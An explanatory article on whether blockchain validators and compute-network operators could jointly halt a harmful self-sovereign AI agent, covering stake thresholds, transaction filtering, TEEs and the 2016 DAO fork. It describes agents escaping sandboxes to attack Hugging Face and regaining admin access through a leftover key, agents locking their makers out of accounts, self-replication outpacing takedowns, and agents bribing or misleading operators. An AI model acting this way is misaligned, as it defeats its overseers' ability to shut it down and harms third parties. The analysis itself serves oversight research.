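# Can Distributed Node Operators Coordinate to Halt a Harmful Autonomous Agent?

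## What is an autonomous agent on decentralized infrastructure, and what would halting it mean?

An autonomous agent on decentralized infrastructure is a program that is driven by an AI model, holds its own money, and runs at least partly on machines belonging to many independent owners. An ordinary AI agent runs on one company's servers under a paid account, and either the company or the account holder can shut it down. Builders of decentralized agents aim to remove that power from both. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and found that the main motive was trust, since people who deposit money with an agent want to know that its maker cannot take the money.

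The same property becomes a problem when the agent does harm. If no single party can switch it off, the people who run the machines would have to do so together. Such an agent uses several kinds of machines at once, and how many operators must agree and how long they would need depend on the kind.

### The machines underneath

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transactions that many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of. Transactions join the ledger in batches called blocks. Every node checks each new block against the same rules and discards any block that breaks them, so nobody can alter a balance by tampering with one machine. A person or company that runs a node is a node operator. Some node operators are validators, who propose new blocks and vote on the blocks that others propose. A validator usually has to lock up money first, called a stake, as a guarantee of good conduct.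 On many networks, the protocol can destroy part of the stake if the validator breaks certain rules, for instance by voting for two conflicting blocks. A validator's vote generally counts in proportion to its stake.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that every node executes in the same way. It can hold money and pay it out under its own rules. As Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, point out, nobody can change or end such a program once it is on the chain, not even the person who put it there, unless the code itself provides for that. (Many contracts do, usually by giving an administrator a special key.)

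Heavy computation is impractical on a blockchain because every node repeats every step. "You cannot run AI agents on blockchain," a developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues. The agent's model has to run on an ordinary computer, and one place to find one is a decentralized compute network. This is a market where many independent owners rent out computers, and a protocol matches them with customers and pays them. On io.net and Render Network, for example, owners of graphics processors earn tokens for verified uptime and performance.

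The owner of a rented machine could look into its memory and copy the agent's keys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by running the agent in a sealed area of the processor whose contents the owner cannot read or alter. Intel, AMD and ARM all sell the technology, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend it to the graphics processors on which AI models run. A TEE can also prove which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. The chip signs a certificate that contains a hash of the running code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does, and anyone can check it against the hash of the published code. Phala, a compute network discussed below, rents out machines with TEEs. A TEE does not prevent the owner from cutting the machine's power.

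### One agent, taken apart

Somebody has to run the model that does an agent's reasoning. Most agents send their requests to an AI company and pay for each one, so the company can stop an agent instantly by banning its account, as Hu and colleagues note. An agent can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, on rented hardware. It can also buy from a seller that doesn't require an account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells model computing for cryptocurrency. A company still runs the hardware in that case, but it has no customer records to look up.

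One experiment came closer to putting the network itself on a blockchain, but remained far from doing so. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose neural network has 416 weights, compared with billions in a large language model. The weights follow mathematically from the agent's private key, and a test version of the Solana blockchain checked a proof of that link at every step, so an impostor with different weights could not take the agent's place. But the network still ran on a single host, and Suzuki concedes that the host's operator could halt or seize it.

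The agent also has a memory, a database of past exchanges and notes, normally stored on the same machine as the program that keeps the agent running. Because the underlying model stays fixed, Hu and colleagues trace an agent's identity to its written instructions, its memory and its interactions with the world. The memory matters for a shutdown because anyone with a copy of it and the instructions can start much the same agent again elsewhere.

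A blockchain account's private key is a secret number, and whoever knows it can sign payments from the account. The key sits on whatever machine runs the agent, ideally inside a TEE, where the host cannot access it. Even then, people may keep some control over the agent. Another developer told Hu and colleagues that updates to an agent in a TEE can depend on a single key, several people signing jointly, or a vote by an online organisation.

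The agent's money is an entry in the ledger, and every node keeps a copy of that entry. The ledger also holds the agent's contracts, such as a token it has issued to raise funds. A fire in the data centre would destroy the agent's program but not its money or contracts.

An agent also needs ways to reach people, such as X accounts and email addresses. Ordinary companies run these and can close them, even if the agent holds a wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent independent, since operators may still shut down its model or the servers it runs on.

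### When is an agent self-sovereign?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent has four defining properties. It works without real-time oversight (operational independence) and funds itself without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself, which makes it difficult in practice for any single party to shut it down (persistence). It also changes its tactics, tools or code when conditions change (adaptive capability).

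Holding one's own keys is therefore only part of it. Qu and colleagues arrange the road to full self-sovereignty in four levels. At level 1 a sponsor pays for everything, and ending the process or revoking its credentials is enough. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

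Inference here means the model's computing, and retries are the waste from failed attempts. An agent at this level is solvent and still easy to kill, because it depends on one host or one account. At level 3 it buys further machines and copies itself onto them, and its line survives as long as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

that is, as long as new copies appear faster than others remove them. Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own methods when platforms act against it.

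Time matters in the second inequality. Suppose, for illustration, that each running copy produces another every seven days on average, while operators need ten days on average to find and remove one. The population then grows at a rate of 1/7 − 1/10, or about 4.3% a day, and doubles roughly every sixteen days even though operators keep shutting copies down. If operators cut the removal time to five days, the population halves about every twelve days. Money also limits growth, because every copy needs paid computing. Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, regards this cost as the only limit on replication that is inherent to AI.

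In April 2026, Qu and colleagues argued that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. They based this partly on a 2025 result in which leading agents succeeded 2.5% of the time on a benchmark of freelance jobs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about what agents can earn now. Qu and colleagues also questioned whether agents can stay reliable over long periods and modify themselves without damaging themselves. It is harder to tell whether those doubts are out of date. Ball thinks today's best systems may already have all four properties.

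### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the technical systems beneath an agent resist collapse and a single party's attempt to intervene or end the agent. They divide these systems into six layers, with the agent at the top.

| Layer | What it does for the agent | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Carries data through cables, data centres and wireless links | Telecommunications companies, under national law |
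| Internet protocol | Routes data, around a blocked path if necessary | Internet providers, following common standards |
| Blockchain | Keeps balances and executes smart contracts | Validators, thousands of them on a large network |
| Compute network | Finds machines for the agent's work and pays their owners | Independent machine owners, under a protocol |
| TEE | Seals the agent's program and keys | The machine's owner hosts it and a chip maker designed it; neither can look inside |
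| Agent | Model, instructions, memory and keys | No outside party, if the layers below hold |

The word "one" in the definition matters because a system can be very hard in this sense and still be stopped if enough of its operators act together. Hu and Rong accept that a supermajority of a blockchain's validators could change or stop a contract. But they go too far when they write that a validator cannot selectively censor a contract without violating protocol rules. Ethereum has long let a block's proposer choose which transactions to include, and leaving out a valid one has not broken any rule.

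Each layer protects an agent, but a failure in any layer also harms it, so the layers' protection doesn't simply add up. The agent is only as hard to halt as the most vulnerable part it cannot replace. For example, an agent that depends on its audience on X is about as hard to halt as its account there is to shut down. The four best-known experiments look rather different when judged by their most vulnerable irreplaceable part.

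Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the researcher Andy Ayrey, would have been relatively easy to halt. It asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its admirers launched a token whose market value peaked at $1 billion. Sources disagree about how freely it acted. Hu and Rong describe it as operating its own social media account. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, a profile from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes it as having limited autonomy to post. According to Nous Research, an AI company, a human pasted the model's output into X and its creator held the keys. Nous Research was promoting its own experiment and benefited from the contrast. But even if the agent did run its own account, X could have silenced it by suspending that account.

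Freysa was a game in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize pool. Under its rules, persuading the agent was the only way to change its decisions about the money, and Hu and Rong count it as sovereign within that one domain. The rules did not determine who could shut down the model.

TEE_HEE, an experiment that Nous Research built with engineers from Teleport and Flashbots, ran its program inside a TEE to keep its makers out of its accounts. The program logged in to an email account and an X account, replaced both passwords with new ones it generated inside the TEE, and removed the phone numbers, linked apps and open sessions that its makers could have used to get back in. Its Ethereum key never left the TEE either. However, the model's answers came from OpenRouter, an outside service that the makers had to trust. By design, the program printed its account logins for them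 after seven days. It also ran on a single machine, which Nous Research wrote that they could unplug.

Spore.fun is the hardest of the four. Marvin Tong of Phala created it as a contest in which AI agents breed, and Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild* as an experiment in artificial evolution outside a closed simulation. Each agent keeps its keys in a TEE on Phala's network and issues a token on Solana. When the token reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent may produce two offspring. Agents that fail to make money destroy themselves. Hu and Rong call the arrangement near-maximally sovereign, arguing that even the developers cannot end an agent or access its keys.

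That verdict seems generous. The agents depend on a single compute network, Phala, which says that its own TEE servers host them. Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents also depend on a single business, issuing memecoins, and that a change in platform policy could ruin it. People still help shape new agents, too. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how holders of a parent agent's token vote on the character of its offspring.

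### Rogue agents that somebody could still unplug

Whether an agent is harmful is a separate question from whether anyone can switch it off. In July 2026, OpenAI had harmful agents that it could switch off. It was testing the hacking skills of several models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers from which they were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company disclosed its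 involvement two days later.

Ball calls these agents rogue because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval, but not sovereign, because the model's parameters never left OpenAI's machines. The agents ran code on other companies' machines, but they did not try to copy the parameters or obtain replacement computing. As a last resort, an employee could have physically cut the power to the right machine. Ball expects that agents will eventually be both rogue and self-sovereign. Hyperdimensional also accepts that some self-sovereign agents could obey the law, and argues against banning all of them.

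OpenAI's response suggests how long a shutdown can take even for a sole owner. The company stopped the active test runs soon after it began to investigate the alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it shut down all work with that family of models and locked away their weights on 23 July, four days after the alert. On 29 July staff found one more saved version in use and shut that down too. OpenAI's shutdown came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face, which had wound down after many of the agents' runs cut off on 12 July, a week before the alert. METR does not know why those runs stopped.

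OpenAI owned the machines, knew roughly where to look and didn't have to persuade anyone. Independent operators would have to agree to act before doing much of the same work.

### Three things that halting can mean

Halting an agent can mean stopping its computation, stopping its spending, or preventing it from having any effect on a particular blockchain. Different people can do each of these, and an agent halted in one way may continue to operate in others.

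To stop the computing, someone must switch off the machines that run the model and the program around it, or cut off the supply of model answers. Machine owners and model sellers can do this, though the owner of a rented TEE may be unable to tell which sealed program is the harmful one. The stop lasts only until somebody restarts the agent. Suzuki's small agent needed its host to restart it twice during a 2.36-day run, and each time it picked up its history on the blockchain with no rejected steps. The effects of an agent's actions can also remain after its computing stops. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store. OpenAI reports that they used these to give themselves administrator access again.

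The agent's spending stops only if its money runs out or someone freezes its accounts, blocking them while the rest of the network keeps running. Qu and colleagues write that cryptographic wallets cannot be disabled at the protocol level. This holds only while validators leave the protocol's rules unchanged, and it does not cover stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency), which their issuers can often freeze in a given account. An agent without money cannot renew its computing, but it may keep running for a while on what it has prepaid, and anyone who wants it back can send it funds from a new account.

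Halting an agent is further complicated if it has copies. Qu and colleagues describe families of agents that share one wallet, families in which each copy has its own, and a mixed form in which each copy pays a kind of tax into a shared fund. Freezing a shared wallet could cut off funds to the whole family, but if each copy has its own, operators would have to find every wallet.

Validators can stop an agent's effects on a given chain by leaving its transactions out of their blocks, which is transaction filtering, or by stopping the whole chain from producing blocks, which the industry calls a halt. Filtering the agent's own account is not enough if other users can still call its contracts. Suzuki's agent is unusually vulnerable to being stopped because the chain accepts its next step only if its key is valid, its signed history is moving forward and its account holds a positive balance.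 An empty account therefore ends its progress on that chain at once, even if the host keeps running the network in private. Most agents have no such rule. An agent with contracts on Ethereum and savings on Solana could lose all access to Ethereum and still use those savings to pay for its computing.

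## How many validators must agree, and what can each number achieve?

Votes are weighted by stake, so the share of stake that agrees matters more than the number of people. The same share gives different powers on different chains, because chains react differently to missing votes. Cosmos is a family of blockchains that share the same voting software. A Cosmos-type chain adds a block only after validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed it. Ethereum adds a block with roughly majority support and makes it final later, once two thirds of the stake has voted for it. Nodes will no longer discard a block once it is final.

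### A minority that leaves the agent out

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and picks one validator at random to propose the block for each. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) explain in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that the proposer alone controls which transactions go in, but only for that slot. A single validator who refuses an agent's payment therefore delays it by 12 seconds. Proposers on a Cosmos-type chain take turns in proportion to their stake, so a single refusal has much the same effect there. In *The Problem of Censorship*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2015) described how a group with less than a third of the votes can keep a transaction out of its own blocks, but the transaction will enter the next block that somebody else makes.

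The delay grows with the size of the group. Suppose that producers of a share c of all blocks leave the transaction out, that everyone else includes it at the first opportunity, and that each slot's producer is an independent random draw. The chance that the transaction gets in at exactly the k-th slot is c^(k−1) × (1−c), and the average of k is 1/(1−c). The expected wait is therefore

12 / (1 − c) seconds.

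The chance that the transaction is still waiting after n slots is c^n. An hour has 300 slots.

| Share of blocks that leave it out | Expected wait | Chance of being kept out for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 22 seconds | Practically zero |
| 80% | 1 minute | Practically zero |
| 90% | 2 minutes | About 2 in 100 trillion |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 74% |

*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) attributed 46% of Ethereum blocks to filtering firms after the United States sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash. The 80% row also has a real counterpart. Specialist firms called builders assemble most Ethereum blocks and pay validators to propose them. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. Together, those two companies could have made an agent wait a minute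 on average without asking any validator to take part.

A one-minute delay matters to an agent that trades, since prices can move against it while its order waits, but it hardly matters to an agent that pays for its computing once a month. Either agent needs to get only one transaction into a block to move its money to a new account that is on nobody's list. The average wait would reach a day only if producers outside the agreement made no more than about 14 of every 100,000 blocks.

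An outsider could also pay producers to leave a transaction out. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that ten euro cents per slot, or €30 an hour, would have kept out the median Ethereum transaction in late 2025 if every producer took the better offer. But the agent can raise its own fee, and it has the advantage because the blocker has to pay in every slot while the agent pays only once.

### A minority that makes threats

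Feather forking lets a minority get others to filter transactions for it. Wahrstätter and colleagues credit the idea to Andrew Miller, and the original 2013 post, *Feather-fork*, applies it to chains like Bitcoin, where block producers called miners compete with computing power and the longest chain wins. A group of miners announces that it will ignore any block containing a blacklisted transaction and build on the block before it. If the rest of the network gets too far ahead, the group gives up and rejoins. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) contrasts this with a hard fork, whose supporters stay on their own version of the chain however far it falls behind.

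A group with 20% of the computing power has a 0.2² chance, or 4%, of making the next two blocks, which is enough to overtake a block containing a blacklisted transaction. Any miner who includes such a transaction therefore gives up 4% of the expected reward. A block earned 25 bitcoins in 2013, so the transaction would have needed a fee of more than one bitcoin to be worth including. If the other miners believe the group's threat to overtake such blocks, the group never has to carry it out. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) concludes that a convincing attacker might enforce a blacklist at no real cost.

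Miller concedes that the attack fails if more than half of the network runs the standard software, which builds on any valid block. Even when the attack works, a rich agent may just pay the higher fee. The threat is also weaker on Ethereum, where a committee of validators votes on the chain in every slot. If 20 of every 100 votes go against a block, it still has 80. A rival block in the next slot gets a temporary bonus for arriving on time, but the bonus is worth only 40 votes, so validators running the standard software stay with the first block.

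### More than a third

Validators holding a third of the stake can halt a Cosmos-type chain by not voting. According to the protocol's documentation, Cosmos' *Byzantine Consensus Algorithm*, validators vote on each proposed block twice. If more than two thirds of the stake approves the block in the first vote, they hold a second, and if more than two thirds approves again, the block joins the chain. Otherwise the next proposer tries. When exactly a third of the stake doesn't vote, the remaining two thirds falls just short of the requirement, so no new blocks are added. Contracts then stop running and balances stop moving, both for the agent and for everyone else on the chain.

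The coalition can also keep voting but reject only the blocks that contain the agent's transactions. The waiting-time formula then no longer applies, because a willing proposer can't get the transactions through, and the agent stays out for as long as the coalition holds. According to the documentation, this would slow the chain down. For example, if the coalition proposes a third of the blocks and all the other proposers keep including the agent's transactions, only one proposal in three succeeds. The other proposers can restore the normal speed by leaving the agent out too, which gives them a reason to comply.

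A Cosmos-type chain halts when validators holding a third of the stake stop participating, and it restarts only when validators holding more than two thirds act together. In Cosmos' guide to possible breakdowns, *The 4 Classes of Faults on Mainnet*, the network is expected to wait for the missing validators to return. If they don't, the community may have to remove them manually and continue without them. According to the protocol documentation, agreement on such repairs depends on "human coordination via internet media." Operators could use the pause to install software that freezes the agent's account, but nobody can move money on the chain until they agree.

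These thresholds also apply to some decentralized compute networks. Akash Network's *Consensus Layer* describes a computer-rental market that runs on the Cosmos voting software. With 100 equal validators, the network needs 67 working to continue, so 34 could halt its ledger. Halting the ledger would not switch off the rented machines, which belong to other people.

The same third achieves much less on Ethereum. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, explains that validators with a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final by withholding their votes. New blocks are still added, though, so the agent's payments still go through. The agent would notice only if it dealt with someone who waits for finality before accepting money. Meanwhile the coalition would lose part of its stake to the inactivity leak, which gradually drains validators who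 don't vote with the majority until they hold less than a third and finality resumes.

Buterin wrote that no design can absolutely prevent a group with more than a third of the votes from filtering out transactions. This is right for Cosmos-type chains, whose software was one of his post's main examples. On Ethereum as it now works, a group needs more than half of the votes to exclude transactions, according to the guide.

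### A majority that also rejects other people's blocks

If validators with 51% of the stake only leave the agent's transactions out of their own blocks, the agent still gets them included after an average wait of 24 seconds. To exclude it permanently, the majority must also reject other producers' blocks that contain its transactions.

Suppose that validators with 60% of Ethereum's stake agree to do this, and an outsider proposes a block containing the agent's payment. The coalition votes for the preceding block instead. The next member to propose a block builds on that earlier one, skipping the outsider's. The new branch gets 60 votes for every 40 on the old one. Standard software follows the branch with more votes, so even the outsiders switch to it, and the payment is pending again. The outsider who proposed the block loses its reward and has good reason to leave out the agent's payments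 next time. In effect, the majority has imposed a soft fork, which tightens the rules without anyone else installing new software.

Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that if more than half of the validators filter transactions, no protocol that relies on staked votes can be censorship-resilient, even if messages travel instantly. They call a chain censorship-resilient if any transaction that reaches the honest validators enters the ledger within a fixed time, apart from a negligible chance of failure.

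In their proof, Wahrstätter and colleagues treat filtering as a form of sabotage. A filtering validator may refuse to include a transaction, pass it on, build on a chain that contains it, or vote for a block that contains it. A malicious validator can do all of this too, and earlier work had shown that no such protocol can guarantee progress when more than half of its validators are malicious. They consider two groups of validators that together make up more than half. In one world, the first group is malicious and the second filters; in the other, they swap roles. The honest validators observe the same thing in both worlds, so no rule in the protocol can identify the filterers and work around them.

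The theorem shows that no transaction is guaranteed to get through when a majority filters, but not that every filtering majority will succeed. It assumes that filterers may use all four refusals, and a majority that uses only the first achieves a short delay. It also covers only a single chain. Still, the result means that technical defences against filtering are limited. Inclusion lists, a planned Ethereum feature, would let a committee demand that a block include certain transactions, but a determined majority could still shut out an agent's transactions by voting for blocks that ignored the list.

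The majority still faces two practical difficulties. It has to recognise the agent's transactions, including those from new accounts, and checking what each transaction does exposes validators to floods of junk that takes a lot of computation to check. Users might also rebel. According to the Ethereum guide, the expected response to a hostile majority is for the community to move to the honest minority's version of the chain, which would leave the majority's stake nearly worthless. The community could also expel the offending validators and make them queue to return. Adding enough validators through this queue to double the total stake would take about 200 days. Both responses depend on users seeing the majority as attackers, so if most users wanted the agent gone, the majority would probably face little risk of either.

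### Two thirds, and then everyone

A coalition with two thirds of the stake on Ethereum can make its preferred blocks final on its own. On a Cosmos-type chain, a coalition with more than two thirds can likewise keep producing blocks while the rest object. According to the Ethereum guide, the Ethereum coalition can also change past blocks, which might let it undo a payment the agent has already made. Reversing final blocks is very expensive, though, because it makes the protocol destroy more than a third of all stake. Halataei (2026), in *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break*, counted 44.69 million ether (Ethereum's currency) staked in November 2026, so the loss would be about 15 million ether.

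Under the existing rules, validators cannot take the agent's money, whatever their share of the vote. The guide calls it a common misconception that attackers could drain arbitrary accounts. Nodes would discard a block containing a payment that the owner had not signed, even if validators had approved it. Cosmos warns that more than two thirds of its validators could commit arbitrary changes, but users who run their own nodes could still reject them.

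To confiscate the agent's balance or delete its contract, operators need a hard fork, in which nodes install software with new rules. No percentage of stake determines whether the fork succeeds, because exchanges, wallet companies and ordinary users also run nodes and can refuse the new software. Those who refuse stay on the old chain, where the agent still has its money. The fork works to the extent that the old chain loses its users and value.

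Planned hard forks are slow. On 26 November 2026, Ethereum's developers scheduled the next one, Glamsterdam, for a test network on 15 December but still had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Glamsterdam changes far more than one account's balance, so it is a poor guide to how long an emergency fork would take, though anyone proposing one would have to persuade much the same people.

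### How many people is that?

Stake is so concentrated that a few large holders can often reach these shares, even on a network with thousands of validators. Halataei collected the voting weights from fifteen networks on 15 November 2026 to estimate how many secret keys a quantum computer would have to break to take over each vote. The same figures show the smallest number of keys whose owners could reach each threshold by agreeing.

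| Network | Voting keys | Keys for over a third | Keys for over half | Keys for over two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Hub | 180 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| NEAR | 342 | 10 | 17 | 26 |
| Solana | 662 | 18 | 39 | 77 |
| Ethereum | 807,356 | 7,682 | 109,030 | 341,778 |

Three key holders could therefore halt the Cosmos Hub, the original Cosmos chain. The largest of them holds 19% of its stake. Restarting the chain without these three would take many more people, and if the three refused to return, the others would first have to agree to remove them.

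The Ethereum row overstates the difficulty, because one large firm may hold thousands of keys. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) lists the biggest stakers. Lido, a service that pools customers' ether, has 22.3% of the stake, the exchange Binance has 8.3%, and another pool, ether.fi, has 5.2%. Together these three hold more than a third. Adding Coinbase, Kraken, Figment and Blockdaemon brings the total to 50.5%. All ten stakers listed hold about 55%, well short of two thirds.

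Seven phone calls would not be enough to reach half of Ethereum's stake, though. Cointelegraph's *Coinbase's Ethereum staking dominance risks overcentralization* reports that Lido spreads its stake over dozens of operators, and each of them would have to cooperate. Lido's share is also shrinking, from 32.5% in May 2022 to 20.7% in June 2026, according to the research firm Four Pillars. Estimates of how much stake each company runs are uncertain. Coinbase reported running 11.42% of staked ether in March 2025, more than twice its share in the list by Jiang and colleagues. A difference that large probably reflects the method of counting as well as any real decline.

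### Getting them to act together

Even when only a few people are needed, they still have to do the same thing at the same time. They need a signal to act, a channel they trust, and a default action that each can take without further discussion. Bitcoin had all of these when its chain split by accident in 2013. According to *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, the developers settled on a simple remedy, which was to return to the older version of the software. A few of them held a key that let them send an alert to every copy of the program. The operator of one large mining pool, BTC Guild, then downgraded, which was enough by itself to give the old branch most of the computing power. The paper argues that a delay of even a few hours would have been very risky.

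Everyone in that case wanted a single working chain, and nobody stood to gain from the split. Operators facing an agent might disagree about whether it is harmful. The agent could also interfere with their coordination. The Ethereum guide lists misinformation and bribes to key people as ways to attack a network's community, and an agent that writes well and has money could use both. Cosmos tells its operators to trust only its Twitter account, code repository and blog for official news, and to treat its forum and chat groups as unofficial. This rule helps against forged alerts unless someone takes over the official accounts.

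In theory, a single public message can assemble a coalition. In a model by Yeo and Zhang, one validator posts a proposal to exclude some of the others and share their rewards. Each validator's best choice is to join, because anyone who stays out risks exclusion. Jiang and colleagues object that large holders may do worse this way. If the coalition must include most validators to avoid notice, its members gain little from the few they exclude, while a large holder who joins too late loses everything. In their simulation of Ethereum, with stake grouped into 10,040 validators, large holders as a group lost out once the coalition needed more than about 5,800 members. Without large holders, small validators would struggle to reach half of the stake.

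Validators who exclude an agent have no such rewards to divide, so they would need another motive, such as legal pressure or fear that their stake will lose value. On most chains, standard software also includes any valid transaction that pays a high enough fee, so an operator who hesitates keeps processing the agent's transactions. Some people in the Ethereum community have called for rehearsals of the response to a hostile majority, so that operators would not have to work out the procedure during an attack.

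## How did Ethereum reverse the DAO theft, and why did it take a month?

Ethereum's operators had to improvise such a procedure in the summer of 2016, after a thief took 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. They returned the money through a hard fork 33 days later. Ethereum still relied on miners then, so a soft fork needed a majority of computing power rather than stake.

### A theft with a waiting period

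The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization) was a smart contract that pooled its investors' ether and let them vote on how to invest it. According to Fortune (2016), it raised more than $150 million in May 2016. An investor who disliked the fund's choices could split off and take a share of the ether into a child DAO, a new contract with the same code.

On 17 June an attacker found a way to take the same share many times. Buterin (2016) explained the method in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* while the theft was still going on. The attacker called the split function, then called it again from inside the first call, collecting ether each time in a single transaction. The next day, Fortune quoted an open letter from someone claiming to be the attacker. The letter writer put the amount taken at 3,641,694 ether, about a third of the fund and worth roughly $50 million, and called it rightful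 because the code had allowed it.

The stolen ether was now in a child DAO, and the code prevented anyone from withdrawing ether from a child DAO during its creation period, which had about 27 days left. This applied to the thief too, so the ether had to stay at a publicly known address until at least 14 July. Even then, the thief could only begin the process of withdrawing it.

Buterin proposed a soft fork the same day. Miners would reject as invalid any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children, which would freeze the ether while people discussed whether to return it. Supporters of a full reversal wanted to move faster, and their petition, *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO*, suggested a soft fork on 23 June and a hard fork on 27 June, ten days after the theft. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally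 worth about $100 million, into their own contract. People called this contract the Whitehat DAO and the thief's contract the Dark DAO.

### A vote on a freeze

On 24 June the developers of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, released a version that let miners vote on the soft fork. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners would vote by changing the block gas limit. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, and users pay for the gas their transactions consume. The limit sets how much gas a block may use, and each miner can move it slightly up or down. It stood at 4.7 million. Miners who supported the soft fork would run the new version with a special option that pushed the limit down towards "Pi million". If the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, about six days after the release, every miner running the new version would start blocking withdrawals,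 including those who had voted against.

Miners who did nothing counted as voting against the freeze, because the old software kept the gas limit up. If the freeze passed, they would lose any block they mined that included a forbidden withdrawal. The freeze would cover all child DAOs, including those of honest investors, though the developers promised to exempt the honest investors' DAOs later. People who ran nodes without mining had no vote and didn't need new software.

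The Bitcoin researcher Paul Sztorc predicted that miners would accept a bounty of 1 million ether to let the thief move the rest. Buterin disagreed in the IBTimes UK interview *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*. He argued that a mining pool that deserted the freeze alone would lose its blocks, so the thief would have to win over many pools at once. The freeze failed for another reason, so neither view was tested.

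### Unpaid work

Ten days after the theft, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, students at Cornell University, and their professor Emin Gün Sirer argued on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that the freeze would let anyone jam the network at almost no cost.

A miner normally earns a gas fee from the sender for running a transaction, even if it fails partway through. The transaction's effects enter the ledger only if it succeeds. A miner who ran a transaction that touched the Dark DAO would have to drop it and earn nothing. The miner couldn't include its effects, because the majority would reject the block. The miner also couldn't collect the fee by recording the transaction as failed, because it had not failed under Ethereum's rules and every node would discard the block.

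But the miner would already have done the work. Hess, Keefer and Sirer gave the example of a program that computes a million hashes before it calls the Dark DAO. The attacker pays nothing and can send another such transaction. Miners also pick the transactions with the highest fees first, so the attacker can get ahead of other users by offering an enormous fee that will never have to be paid. Most blocks would be nearly empty. Miners who ignored the freeze would make fuller blocks, but the majority would reject them. Nobody would lose money to theft, but contracts would run slowly or not at all while the attack lasted.

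Miners might try to spot the forbidden call by reading a program before running it. The three replied that an attacker could disguise the address and have the program reconstruct it while running. More thorough reading could take longer than running the program, and no general method can predict what every program will do. Another suggestion was to have ordinary nodes run each transaction and pass on only the harmless ones. These nodes would then be doing unpaid work themselves, and some might leave the network. An attacker could also get past them with a program that is harmless up to a certain block and calls the Dark DAO in the next one.

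A new transaction format that required senders to declare in advance every contract they would call might have worked, but there was no time to build and test it. Miners could also have lowered the gas limit for each transaction, which would have reduced the computation needed to check junk but shut out complex contracts. Banning any address that sent junk would have forced the attacker to pay for new addresses, but it risked banning contracts that someone had tricked into making the call. Hess, Keefer and Sirer considered both of these partial remedies. They worried less about the thief than about speculators, who could bet on a fall in the price of ether and then cause one.

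On 28 June, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the flaw for the Ethereum developers, rated its likelihood and severity as high, and noted that voting down the freeze would avoid the danger. Sirer's follow-up post on Hacking Distributed, *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship*, reports that the miners reversed their votes within hours. The price of ether fell by 10%, which reduced the currency's total value by about $100 million.

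### Does the objection still hold?

In the follow-up, Sirer drew the much broader conclusion that even a majority of miners could not exclude transactions based on what the transactions do without exposing themselves to crippling attacks. Buterin told IBTimes UK that this was good, because it left the hard fork as the only practical way to interfere with the protocol, and a hard fork needs the whole community.

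Sirer allowed an exception for anything miners can check with little computation, such as the sender's address. The argument therefore doesn't apply to payments sent from an autonomous agent's known account, because a miner can recognise them without running any code. It still applies to the agent's contracts, which other people's programs can call indirectly.

Even there, later practice suggests that the protection is weaker than Sirer believed. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a filter on Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum. Since January 2026, the operator that orders Linea's transactions has simulated each one and dropped any that would break safety rules that applications have registered. Builders on Ethereum also simulate transactions, mainly to find the most profitable block, and some filtered out Tornado Cash transactions this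 way.

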